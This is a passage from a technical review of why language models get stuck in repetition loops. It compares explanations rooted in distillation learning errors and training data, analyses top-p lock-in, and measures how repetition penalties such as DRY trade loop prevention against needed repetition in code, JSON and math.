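Harder problems also produced more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared greedy decoding on the 20 easiest and the 20 hardest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 13% of its answers to the easy problems and 51% to the hard ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems. They often solved a problem and then got stuck repeating that they were about to give the answer, so they had more chances to loop on problems they could solve.

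The comparison with the teacher shows that learning errors matter, but not how large they are. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a student whose probabilities differ from its teacher's by one percentage point can behave quite differently if the top two tokens are nearly tied. The gap between 30% and 4% could come from a few large errors or many tiny ones.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found an effect of model size, but it defined a loop differently, as a model repeatedly resuming from a point it had already found to be wrong. Under greedy decoding, 83% of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation's failed attempts on AIME 2025 contained such a loop, compared with 52% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Top-p sampling reduced these shares to 48% and 38%, so the decoding rule made at least as much difference as model size.

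The main contrary evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation on their 700 loop-provoking problems. One distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped on only 15.4% of the problems, about half the rate of the ordinary Qwen3-8B. But their totals combine loops of whole statements with loops of digits, which behave differently.

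| Model | Problems with statement loops | Problems with digit loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Statement loops became less common as models got larger in both families, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Digit loops did not, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Digit loops were also frequent in models with no training in long reasoning, which almost never produced statement loops. Duan and colleagues attribute digit loops to calculations whose correct result contains repetition, such as a long run of zeros in a decimal. The zeros fill the recent context, and the model keeps copying them. A learning error at a hard step explains statement loops better than digit loops.

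### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues also explain mathematically how a learning error turns into a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30%. Greedy decoding from the teacher always takes the right step.

The student can easily learn the backward step, because it is the same in every proof. The right step depends on details of the problem. Suppose there are ten possible next steps, each right in a tenth of the training examples, and the student cannot tell these examples apart. It has to use the same probabilities for all of them, and its average loss is:

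−0.3 × log(probability of going back) − 0.7 × (average log-probability of the ten steps)

The loss is lowest, at 2.22, when the student gives a 30% probability to going back and 7% to each of the ten steps. Lowering the probability of going back to 10% and raising the others to 9% each would increase the loss to 2.38. Training therefore leads the student to the probabilities below.

| Next step | Teacher | Student | Student at temperature 0.5 |
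|---|---|---|---|
| The right step | 70% | 7% | 3.5% |
| The nine wrong steps together | 0% | 63% | 31.7% |
| Going back | 30% | 30% | 64.7% |

Greedy decoding from the student goes back because going back has a probability of 30%, while each of the ten other candidates has 7%. If the student then reaches the same point with the same probabilities, it goes back again. Three other candidates would be enough, since each would get 23.3%, still less than 30%.

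The student has correctly learned how often the backward step occurs, but it cannot recognise the right step, and at low temperatures this uncertainty leads to repetition. A higher temperature makes the student go back less often, but the right step still has a probability of only 7% at a temperature of 1.

In language models, a "step" in this argument is a short run of tokens, and nobody can list all the steps a model might take. Pipis and colleagues therefore built a small artificial task in which every possible step can be listed. A path leads from a start node to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with 70% probability and jumped back to the start with 30%. Only the choice of branch is hard to learn, and a model that cannot identify the right one should split the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%.

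They trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such walks. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When they shortened the branches, which makes the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

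In another version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the model trained on these walks reached the goal in about 72% of tests, whereas a perfect learner would almost always succeed. Its walks were also 2.74 times as long on average (67.4 compared with 24.6). Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a stopgap when the learning error is large. The real models showed a similar pattern. The OpenThinker students rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

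One real example fits this account well. The problem asks for the probability that the last of six alphabetically sorted letter pairs contains the letter G. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with only one of the student's.

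### Mistakes that return

A model can also loop when it has learned the probabilities almost perfectly. In a second version of the graph task, each training walk took one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and started again if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would assign each branch a probability of 20% at every visit to the junction.

The trained model's probabilities were off by a few percentage points, but the errors tended to favour the same branches each time. The top-ranked branch was the same on two consecutive visits 80% of the time, so greedy decoding kept trying branches that had already failed. The most visited branch in each walk received an average of 11.84 visits, and only 44% of walks reached the goal. Sampling at a positive temperature fixes the problem when the learning error is this small. About 99% of walks reached the goal at every positive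 temperature tested, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were no longer than a perfect learner's.

At least part of the preference must come from what the model learned. Copying its own earlier choice would be the simplest explanation, but it doesn't explain why the second-ranked branch also stayed the same at 60% of consecutive visits, since greedy decoding never chose that branch.

Pipis and colleagues removed these loops by changing the training walks. After the first visit to the junction, they lowered the probability of every branch already tried by 10 percentage points and moved that probability to the untried branches. A model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. The change works much like a presence penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for anything already used, except that the model learned it from the training data.

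The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose a teacher choosing among ten branches takes the right one with a probability of 50% and each of four wrong ones with 12.5%. A student that cannot tell the branches apart tries a wrong one and returns. It now recognises that branch and gives it a probability of 12.5%, as in the training data. It splits the remaining 87.5% evenly among the other nine, or about 9.7% each, because it still cannot tell which of them is right. Greedy decoding therefore picks the failed branch again. In an experiment with these numbers, the trained model reached the goal in only 15% of greedy walks.

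All these graph results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the models because a padding error had affected the original experiments. The correction changed some details but not the two main mechanisms, and it did not affect the tests of real reasoning models. The graph task is much simpler than mathematical reasoning, so the results show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not how many loops they cause in real reasoning models.

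### Repetition in the training data

An older explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the texts in each of five datasets by their share of duplicate word pairs, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on the more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text. The models also amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

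Repetition dropout is a training method used to test whether repetition in the data is a cause of loops. It prevents the model from attending to many of the repeated phrases in each training text, chosen at random, so the model has to predict the next word without copying from them. On Wikitext-103, this lowered the share of duplicate word pairs under greedy decoding from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it only to 38.3%.

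The method made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26. Copying helps the model predict text that returns to its subject. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier uses of a topic word such as a name, the model gave the next use a noticeably lower probability. Hiding repeated grammatical words made little difference.

Li and colleagues think the self-reinforcement effect also comes from learning from repetitive text. Pipis and colleagues found some support for this in the graph task. They replaced 0.1% of the training walks with endless loops between the start and the junction. The model behaved normally at first, but after a few loops, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. When the model was trained without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant. A few repetitive documents in pretraining could have a similar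 effect on a language model.

Training data can also explain why reasoning models loop more than ordinary chat models. Their training examples are full of restatement, backtracking and second attempts, from which they can learn the easy backward step described above. But a model can loop even if its training examples contain no loops, as Liquid AI's fine-tuning results showed. Removing loops from the data would not make the hard steps easier.

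Increasing model size reduces repetition but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and much more slowly after that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. However, they tested only greedy decoding, and the OPT models are now old.

### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, put the start and the end of a loop into one formula:

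chance of a long loop ≤ chance of entering × (chance of staying at each step)^(number of steps)

A small change in the chance of staying in a loop has a large effect on long loops. Suppose a model enters a loop in 10% of its outputs and stays in it with a probability of 99% at each token. The bound on the share of outputs with loops that last 100 tokens is then 3.7%. Halving the chance of entering a loop lowers the bound to 1.8%. Lowering the chance of staying to 98% instead reduces it to 1.3%.

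Under top-p sampling, the chance of staying in a loop depends only on the tokens that top-p keeps. Lee and colleagues split the probability of these tokens between those that continue the loop and those that leave it, and call the second share the escape mass. Suppose top-p keeps only "river" at 85%, which continues the loop, and "valley" at 10%, which leaves it. The chance of staying is then 85/95, or 89.5%. Raising the probability of a thousand other tokens would not change that chance if top-p still discarded them.

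They also tested how much a loop depends on how it begins. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, replaced two tokens at the start of each loop with likely alternatives, and let the model continue. The share of degenerate texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. Most loops therefore depended on token choices that could easily have been different. Under greedy decoding, however, about four in ten of the affected texts still degenerated, so a single change is often not enough.

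A decoder cannot recognise that moment as it writes, which is a good reason to correct it by training, as FTPO does.

Lee and colleagues give further evidence that damage to a model causes loops. Pruning removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller and faster. After pruning and fine-tuning to restore lost knowledge, the share of degenerate texts rose from 26.6% to about 63% under greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to between 12% and 15% under top-p sampling. The decoding rule was the same before and after, so the increase must come from the model. But for the same model, the rate was also at least four times as high under greedy decoding as under top-p sampling.

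### Locks and near-locks

Chen and Wang instead assume that a loop has begun and ask whether the model can still leave it. The chance that the loop continues is the product of its tokens' probabilities after truncation and penalties, so one token with a probability below 100% is enough to end it eventually. If "river" has a probability of 89.5% after truncation and the other five tokens of the bridge sentence are certain, the chance of ten more copies is 33%.

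Top-p sampling at 0.9 truncates every alternative to a token whose probability reaches 90%. If this happens at every token of the repeated span in every later copy, the loop cannot end. In Chen and Wang's measurements, half of the test sentences reached 90% at every token after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

Applying a temperature of 0.7 before truncation lowers the probability needed to guarantee a lock to 82.3%. The typical permanent lock began earlier at this temperature on all eleven models.

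Most of the loops in the test of 360 structured outputs described earlier didn't need a lock. Sampling from the full distribution can never lock, yet switching truncation off at a temperature of 0.6 only reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 59 to 53 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 40 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Lowering the temperature can make a loop last much longer. Suppose every token in a loop has log-odds of 6, or a probability of 99.75%. At a temperature of 1, the loop has about a 0.06% chance of lasting 3,000 tokens. A temperature of 0.6 divides the logits by 0.6, which raises the log-odds to at least 10 and reduces the chance of leaving the loop at each token to at most 1 in 22,000. The loop then has at least an 87% chance of lasting 3,000 tokens, and a user waiting for an answer would not notice the difference between it and a permanent loop.

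Truncation is therefore only part of the explanation. The main cause is the model's confidence in the repeat, which a low temperature increases. A lock is the extreme case, in which waiting longer cannot help.

### Fixed and growing penalties

A subtractive penalty lowers the log-odds of the loop token by at most the amount it subtracts. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes every other token once the loop token's probability reaches 90%, or log-odds of 2.2. A penalty of 2 raises this threshold to log-odds of 4.2, or a probability of 98.5% before the penalty.

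| Penalty on the loop token | Log-odds at which top-p 0.9 locks | Probability before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 96.1% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 99.45% |

These figures apply when the penalty doesn't affect the alternatives. If the alternatives have also appeared in the text, the penalty lowers their scores too, and the lock can come sooner.

A fixed penalty can only delay a lock, because the repeat keeps getting more probable as the model copies. After 200 copies, the models' log-odds for the typical token reached 6 to 18, and even a penalty of 3 would leave that token locked.

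A penalty that grows with every copy eventually becomes large enough to make escape possible. With a frequency penalty of 0.5, eight copies of the bridge sentence lower the logit of "river" by 4, which is enough if its log-odds were 6. Log-odds of 18 would take 32 copies. Chen and Wang prove that escape under top-p is certain if the penalty at some position outgrows the model's preference for the loop over tokens that have not yet appeared. Those tokens matter because the penalty never lowers their logits.

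The frequency penalty guarantees an escape when it counts the whole text, but by default llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. The bridge sentence has six tokens, so "river" can occur at most eleven times in that window, and the deduction stops growing at 5.5. A 32-token sentence fits into the window only twice, so the deduction for a word that occurs once per sentence cannot exceed 1. The penalty may therefore do very little at its default setting.

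Chen and Wang calculated which of their 150 test spans stayed locked through the last ten copies under top-p 0.9 with different penalties. Gemma-2-2B, which locked least often, has its own column.

| Penalty | Spans still locked, ten models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 71% |
| Presence, 1 | 77–100% | 19% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99% | 15% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | 31–99% | 7% |
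| Stronger multiplicative, last 64 tokens | 0–35% | 0% |
| Frequency, whole text | 0% | 0% |
| DRY | 0–2% | 1% |

The table measures only whether a penalty can end a loop that has already run for a long time, not the harm it does elsewhere. The whole-text frequency penalty ended the loop in every span, but in free generation, at a strength of only 0.1, it lowered the share of requested list items that Llama-3.1-8B produced from 66% to 43%.

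### The blind spot in DRY

DRY is an ideal growing penalty on text without sequence breakers. But its matches stop at breakers such as newlines and colons, so the penalty cannot grow for long in text with many of them.

The limit depends on the longest run of tokens without a breaker. If this run has g tokens, the match before its last token can be at most g − 1 tokens long. With the default settings, DRY's largest possible penalty is therefore 0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3), or zero if g is 2 or less. So when each copy of the bridge sentence has its own line, the penalty stops growing at 4.3, even after a thousand copies.

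Chen and Wang tested this limit by inserting a colon after every few tokens of 40 ordinary sentences and repeating the results on eleven models. The last column of the table gives the share of loops locked under top-p 0.9 without DRY that stayed locked with it.

| Longest run without a breaker | Largest DRY penalty | Log-odds at which a lock is certain | Still locked under DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
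| 2 tokens | 0 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 3 tokens | 0.8 | 3.0 | 98% |
| 4 tokens | 1.4 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 6 tokens | 4.3 | 6.5 | 61% |
| 8 tokens | 13.1 | 15.3 | 0.2% |
| 12 tokens | 123 | 125 | 0% |

The change between six and eight tokens is sharp because the penalty triples while the model's confidence stays the same. After 200 copies, the typical log-odds were above 6.5 on ten of the eleven models but above 15.3 on only two. As a control, Chen and Wang replaced the colons with semicolons, which are not breakers. DRY then unlocked all 2,843 loops that top-p had locked.

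The same limit applies to loops that models generate freely. The 109 loops that survived DRY in the test described earlier all had runs of seven tokens or fewer, as did the 90 that survived it on three other models.

The blind spot matters more because structured output, such as JSON records, tables and lists, has the most breakers and also loops the most. Under the default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 20.8% of structured outputs and never in prose. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16.1% of structured outputs and 7.2% of prose outputs.

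In Chen and Wang's tests, removing the breakers eliminated the loops, but the share of JSON outputs that a program could read fell from 31% to 18% on Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% on Llama-3.1-8B. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports a similar trade-off on tables and dialogues, where the MAUVE score for structure fell from 0.94 to 0.61 without breakers.

### Counting copies

Breakers limit the length of a match, but they don't limit how many times the same text has occurred. Chen and Wang therefore add a second penalty, the count term. It takes the last 24 tokens, including any breakers, finds every earlier place in the last 4,096 tokens where the same 24 occurred in the same order, and counts how often each next token followed them. If the count is at least two, it subtracts:

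0.8 × 3^(count − 2)

The decoder uses the larger of this penalty and the normal DRY penalty. The table shows both for "river" when each copy of the bridge sentence is on its own line and the newline counts as a seventh token.

| Copy the model is writing | DRY penalty | Count | Count term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6th | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 7th | 2.5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 8th | 2.5 | 4 | 7.2 |
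| 9th | 2.5 | 5 | 21.6 |

The DRY penalty stays at 2.5 because only four tokens separate "river" from the start of the line. The count term has no effect at first, but it exceeds the DRY penalty at the eighth copy, and at the ninth it outweighs almost any preference for the loop. It also applies to the breakers, which DRY never penalises.

Chen and Wang compared the samplers on 1,800 structured outputs from five models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters.

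| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term without DRY's own penalty | 92 | 1 |

The 34 remaining loops were short, ending after a median of six copies on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama-3.1-8B. DRY reduced the share of all generated tokens inside loops from 6.9% to 0.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 9.5% to 0.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. A version whose penalty grows linearly instead of exponentially was slower to act. On Qwen3-4B, it left 23 outputs with loops and one at the limit, compared with eight and none for the exponential version.

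These are strong results for a penalty that slows generation by about 5%. They also support the theory, which predicted which loops would survive DRY and what kind of penalty would end them. The count term's guarantee is limited because the term can count only the copies that fit into its 4,096-token window. With the largest preference for a loop that Chen and Wang measured, the guarantee covers spans of up to 678 tokens. The term also counts only exact copies, so it cannot respond to a self-correction loop whose wording changes.

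### Where the two accounts overlap

The two accounts are compatible, because Pipis and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their experiments and Chen and Wang did not try to explain why loops begin. A learning error can make going back the most likely step, copying makes each further repeat more likely, and the decoding rule determines how likely the model still is to escape.

Penalties, like training, can prevent loops. In one set of 500 outputs, Qwen3-4B looped 78 times with the default sampler, 44 times with a presence penalty of 1, and 24 times with a multiplicative penalty of 1.1. Yet in the calculation for established loops, these two penalties left 98% or more of the model's spans locked. They probably worked early, before copying had raised the log-odds too high for them to overcome. Chen and Wang point out that the multiplicative penalty applies to breakers. This may be why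 it did slightly better than DRY, which produced 28 loops.

A decoder might act before any text repeats. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise an approaching statement loop from the model's internal states. Across eight reasoning models, it flagged between 64% and 76% of the loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the repetition began. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal outputs, too many for a program that would interrupt the model at every alarm.

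Training can make an established loop easier to leave. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned Llama-3.1-8B with two methods. FOCUS trains the pruned model to match the original, giving more weight to tokens the original predicts confidently. RePAIR trains the model to favour a normal continuation over a looping one, both starting where the loop began. Together they lowered the share of degenerate texts under top-p sampling to 0.57%, compared with 7.3% for ordinary distillation, but perplexity rose from 21.69 to 23.12. When Lee and colleagues fed the models a sentence repeated ten times, the probability of continuing the repetition rose more slowly after this training.

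Even a model good enough to avoid a loop on its own can get stuck in one if the text before it is repetitive enough. In another example from Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, and repeated the same reasoning several times. When its teacher, QwQ-32B, continued the text from the first contradiction, it found the mistake and solved the problem in all five greedy continuations. When the teacher continued from a later point, where the student had begun to repeat a line of sums, all five continuations looped.

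Ending loops at decoding does not remove the model's tendency to repeat. DRY removed the loops with long unbroken runs, but the number with runs of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83. Chen and Wang suggest that some outputs left one loop and then entered another that DRY could not end. Adding the count term turned a few verbatim loops into near-duplicate lines. On Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%, though the total share of repetitive outputs, counting both kinds, fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

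FTPO's published results count loops but don't measure how strongly the model continues one, so they don't separate entering a loop from staying in it. Running Chen and Wang's method on a model before and after FTPO could do this with little extra work. It would show whether the training also weakens an established loop or only makes loops rarer, leaving the few that remain just as hard to leave.

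## Telling harmful repetition from needed repetition

A penalty strong enough to end an established loop must override a next-token probability close to 1. Models often assign similarly high probabilities to needed repetition, such as a closing bracket, a reused variable name or the second occurrence of a refrain. A decoding penalty depends only on the earlier tokens and their order, while a model can also use their meaning, including what the user asked for. Advocates of training therefore expect learned control to preserve more of the repetition that a task requires. The damage from penalties is well measured, but few tests have looked for the same damage after training.

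### Code, refusals and JSON

Lazaridis and colleagues had Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, answer one Rust programming prompt 30 times with a multiplicative penalty of 1.30. In 22 runs, the model wrote until it reached its output limit while its syntax got steadily worse. In one example, it printed lines with Rust's `writeln!` macro, then switched to `writable!`, which does not exist, because the penalty had lowered the score of `writeln!` for already appearing in the code. At the same setting, the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

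A penalty of 1.15 caused no such harm in the same tests, and Gemma 4 31B wrote normal Rust even at 1.30. One prompt is not enough to estimate a general failure rate, but Lazaridis and colleagues expect similar damage wherever the usual token is only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

Hollows gives the exact condition. Suppose the penalty θ lowers the top token's positive logit z and leaves the runner-up alone. Greedy decoding then switches to the runner-up if the top token's lead was smaller than:

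z × (1 − 1/θ)

The median top logit on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is 24.8. At that value, a repetition penalty of 1.1 replaces the top token unless it leads the runner-up by at least about 2.3 logits, meaning it is roughly ten times as probable. At 1.3, the token needs a lead of 5.7 logits to survive, which makes it roughly 300 times as probable. On 164 Python problems, the size of this lead relative to the required one predicted almost perfectly where the penalty would change StarCoder2-7B's output.

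JSON, a common format for structured data, is especially vulnerable to repetition penalties because its brackets, quotation marks and commas recur throughout an object, and a single wrong one can make the whole object unreadable. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write objects for 200 real-world schemas, which prescribe an object's fields, and counted the outputs that followed their schema.

| Multiplicative penalty | Software | Valid outputs |
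|---|---|---|
| None | transformers | 97% |
| 1.1 | transformers | 95.5% |
| 1.3 | transformers | 23% |
| 1.3 | vLLM | 24% |
| 1.3 | llama.cpp | 29% |
| 1.3, last 64 tokens only | llama.cpp | 12% |

Even the 23% overstates the model's success, because most of those outputs belonged to schemas with no required fields, where the model could write almost nothing. llama.cpp's default 64-token window did poorly, which Hollows attributes to the penalty concentrating on recent tokens, many of which the format requires again. With a penalty of 1.3, applying it to log-probabilities kept 97% of outputs valid, though this also weakens the penalty.

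A mild penalty can improve structured output when loops are the greater danger. Chen and Wang used prompts for long JSON records on which their models often failed even without a penalty. A multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens raised the share of outputs that a program could read from 27% to 51% on Qwen3-4B and from 13% to 36% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure comes from only 45 outputs, but both models improved.

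These results show that settings of roughly 1.1 to 1.15 are usable, but no setting is safe for every model, since raters in the human study of DRY already complained of broken lists at 1.15.

### Copies that the user asked for

DRY avoids much of the damage to brackets and commas because it penalises only the continuation of a repeated sequence. But when a user asks for a sentence five times, DRY also penalises every copy after the first.

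Chen and Wang tested this with twelve prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. An output succeeded if it contained the given text the required number of times, ignoring differences in spacing.

| Request | Llama-3.1-8B | With DRY | Qwen3-4B | With DRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence, 5 or 8 times | 100% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| A paragraph, 3 times | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A four-line chorus after each of 4 verses | 70% | 0% | 80% | 75% |
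| A fixed line in each of 5 to 8 items | 100% | 8% | 82% | 0% |
| All twelve prompts | 95% | 10% | 91% | 12% |

The models were able to follow the requests, since they completed more than nine in ten without DRY. By the third copy of a sentence, DRY's penalty can exceed any preference for a repeat that Chen and Wang measured, and the model then has to write something else even if the user clearly asked for the sentence.

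Qwen3-4B could still write the chorus because the chorus's lines end in newlines, which DRY treats as sequence breakers. DRY fails to stop loops of short lines for the same reason.

Results were worse for longer notes. In ten further tasks, the models had to copy a fixed note of more than 25 tokens into every record of a table or data file. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.8% and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 24.8%. With DRY, both scored zero on every task. The models began to insert extra spaces into later copies of the note, which avoided the penalty by breaking the exact match but also made the copies wrong.

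*Don't Repeat Yourself* tested DRY on prompts that call for exact copying, refrains and repeated labels, and it presents the results as favourable. But its measure, the suffix-extension rate, also falls when DRY spoils a correct copy. Chen and Wang's test counts completed copies, so it is better evidence about needed repetition.

### The conflict over reasoning

Mathematical reasoning also needs exact repetition, because a derivation repeats the same expressions from line to line. The two main studies of DRY differ on whether it harms this reasoning.

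*Don't Repeat Yourself* tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on three benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers in conversations out of 10, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K has school math word problems.

| Rule | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| DRY | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| No-repeat n-grams | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |

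DRY barely changed the scores, while the older rules lowered all of them. The paper concludes that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat.

Chen and Wang tested two smaller models on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. The last column shows the change when they used only their count term, which penalises a continuation once it has followed the same 24 tokens at least twice.

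| Model and benchmark | No penalty | DRY | Change with DRY, in points | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Some errors occur because DRY penalises copying that the answer needs. On one problem, Qwen3-4B derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. A correct copy would have extended a match with the line above, so DRY penalised it. Qwen3-4B lost 85 MATH-500 problems under DRY, and on 58 of them it used up its 8,192 tokens. On the problems Llama-3.1-8B lost, it mostly finished with a wrong answer.

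Both studies used DRY at its default strength, so the conflict must come from something else. The main differences are these:

| | *Don't Repeat Yourself* | Chen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion parameters | 4 and 8 billion |
| Text that DRY searches | Last 1,024 tokens | Last 4,096 tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, no truncation | Temperature 0.6 with top-p |
| Output limit | 256 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
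| Mathematics prompt | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | Step-by-step reasoning, final answer in a LaTeX box |

The left-hand sampling settings and output limit are those of the paper's main tests, and it lists no separate ones for the benchmarks.

When Chen and Wang shortened the search range to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B recovered 5.0 of the 14.2 points it had lost on MATH-500, so the range explains about a third of the largest loss. The change made no clear difference for Llama-3.1-8B.

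Missing answer boxes explain even less of the drop in scores. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer gets no credit, so Chen and Wang also scored unboxed answers, taking them from the end of the text. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's drop on GSM8K from 5.1 to 3.6 points and barely changed the other three drops.

Model size is the most likely remaining explanation. A larger model may give the right token a bigger probability lead over the alternatives, or be better at rephrasing, so that a penalty rarely changes its answer. Nobody has tested this by running DRY on small and large models with identical settings. A reasoning model such as Qwen3-4B also writes much more than an ordinary chat model, which gives DRY many more matches to penalise.

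The conflict is smaller on GSM8K than in the headline figures. If the 70-billion-parameter model answered all 1,319 test problems once under each rule, random variation could hide a loss of about two points. Qwen3-4B, which scored similarly without a penalty, lost 2.5 points. The losses of 11 and 14 points came from MATH-500, which *Don't Repeat Yourself* did not test.

The advice to leave DRY on by default is therefore reasonable for a large chat model that gives short answers, but poor for small reasoning models on hard problems, even though small models need a penalty most.

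### A more selective penalty

The count term nearly matches the original accuracy on all four rows because a derivation seldom repeats 24 tokens exactly, and even when it does, the term allows the first repeats. So most of the harm to reasoning came from DRY acting after a match of only two tokens, and a decoding rule can avoid that harm without encoding any knowledge of mathematics.

Copying is harder to protect. Chen and Wang compared the rules on a stricter set of 16 copying prompts, which also required the right line structure, and on 24 data tasks where the prompt fully determines the answer. The scores for the data tasks and the fixed notes count missing and wrong records together.

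| Test | Model | No penalty | DRY | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested copies, out of 160 | Qwen3-4B | 126 | 29 | 76 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 120 | 17 | 62 |
| Data tasks | Qwen3-4B | 31.3% | 18.6% | 26.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 24.8% | 26.8% |
| Fixed notes | Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 0% | 3.6% |

The count term starts to act at the third copy, so it recovers about half of the copies that DRY loses but hardly any of the fixed notes. Line breaks don't limit it, so it does worse than DRY on blocks of short lines, where it completed 2 of 40 requests on Qwen3-4B compared with DRY's 12.

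The data tasks are a useful check because the models almost never looped on them, so any fall in the score is harm caused by the penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, the count term's apparent advantage over DRY on these tasks is within the margin of error.

Penalizing repetition only after more copies have appeared doesn't solve the problem. Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY on Qwen3-4B and raised the number of earlier recurrences needed to trigger it from two to eight. Structured outputs with loops rose from 8 to 45 out of 360, about as many as with DRY alone. Copying of short blocks improved, but only to the level of DRY alone.

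A rule that only compares tokens can't distinguish eight copies that a user requested from eight copies produced by a loop, because the tokens can be exactly the same. Turning the penalty off for requests that involve copying doesn't help with a long answer that needs one exact quotation, because the answer might loop elsewhere.

### Training that removes copying

A model could in principle tell harmful repetition from needed repetition, but only if training rewards the distinction. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested HAPAX, a training method that doesn't distinguish between the two. They designed it to study how models learn from examples in a prompt, not to prevent loops, but it shows the drawbacks of discouraging copying broadly.

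HAPAX ignores the loss at any position where the token and the one before it have already occurred together in the same text. In a second copy of "The bridge crosses the river.", only the opening "The" would count, so training neither rewards nor penalizes copying the rest. In the training data, 31.7% of tokens were repeats of this kind.

Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, one normally and one with HAPAX. To measure copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored repeats of very similar tokens, lowered accuracy by 89%.

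The smaller amount of training signal did not cause the HAPAX model's low accuracy. Training for a third model ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, that model's accuracy was 93.5%, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model reached 13.3%.

The effect on other abilities depended on whether the answer was already in the prompt. In each task below, the model saw five worked examples first.

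| Task | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Extract a person's name from a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Label the sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
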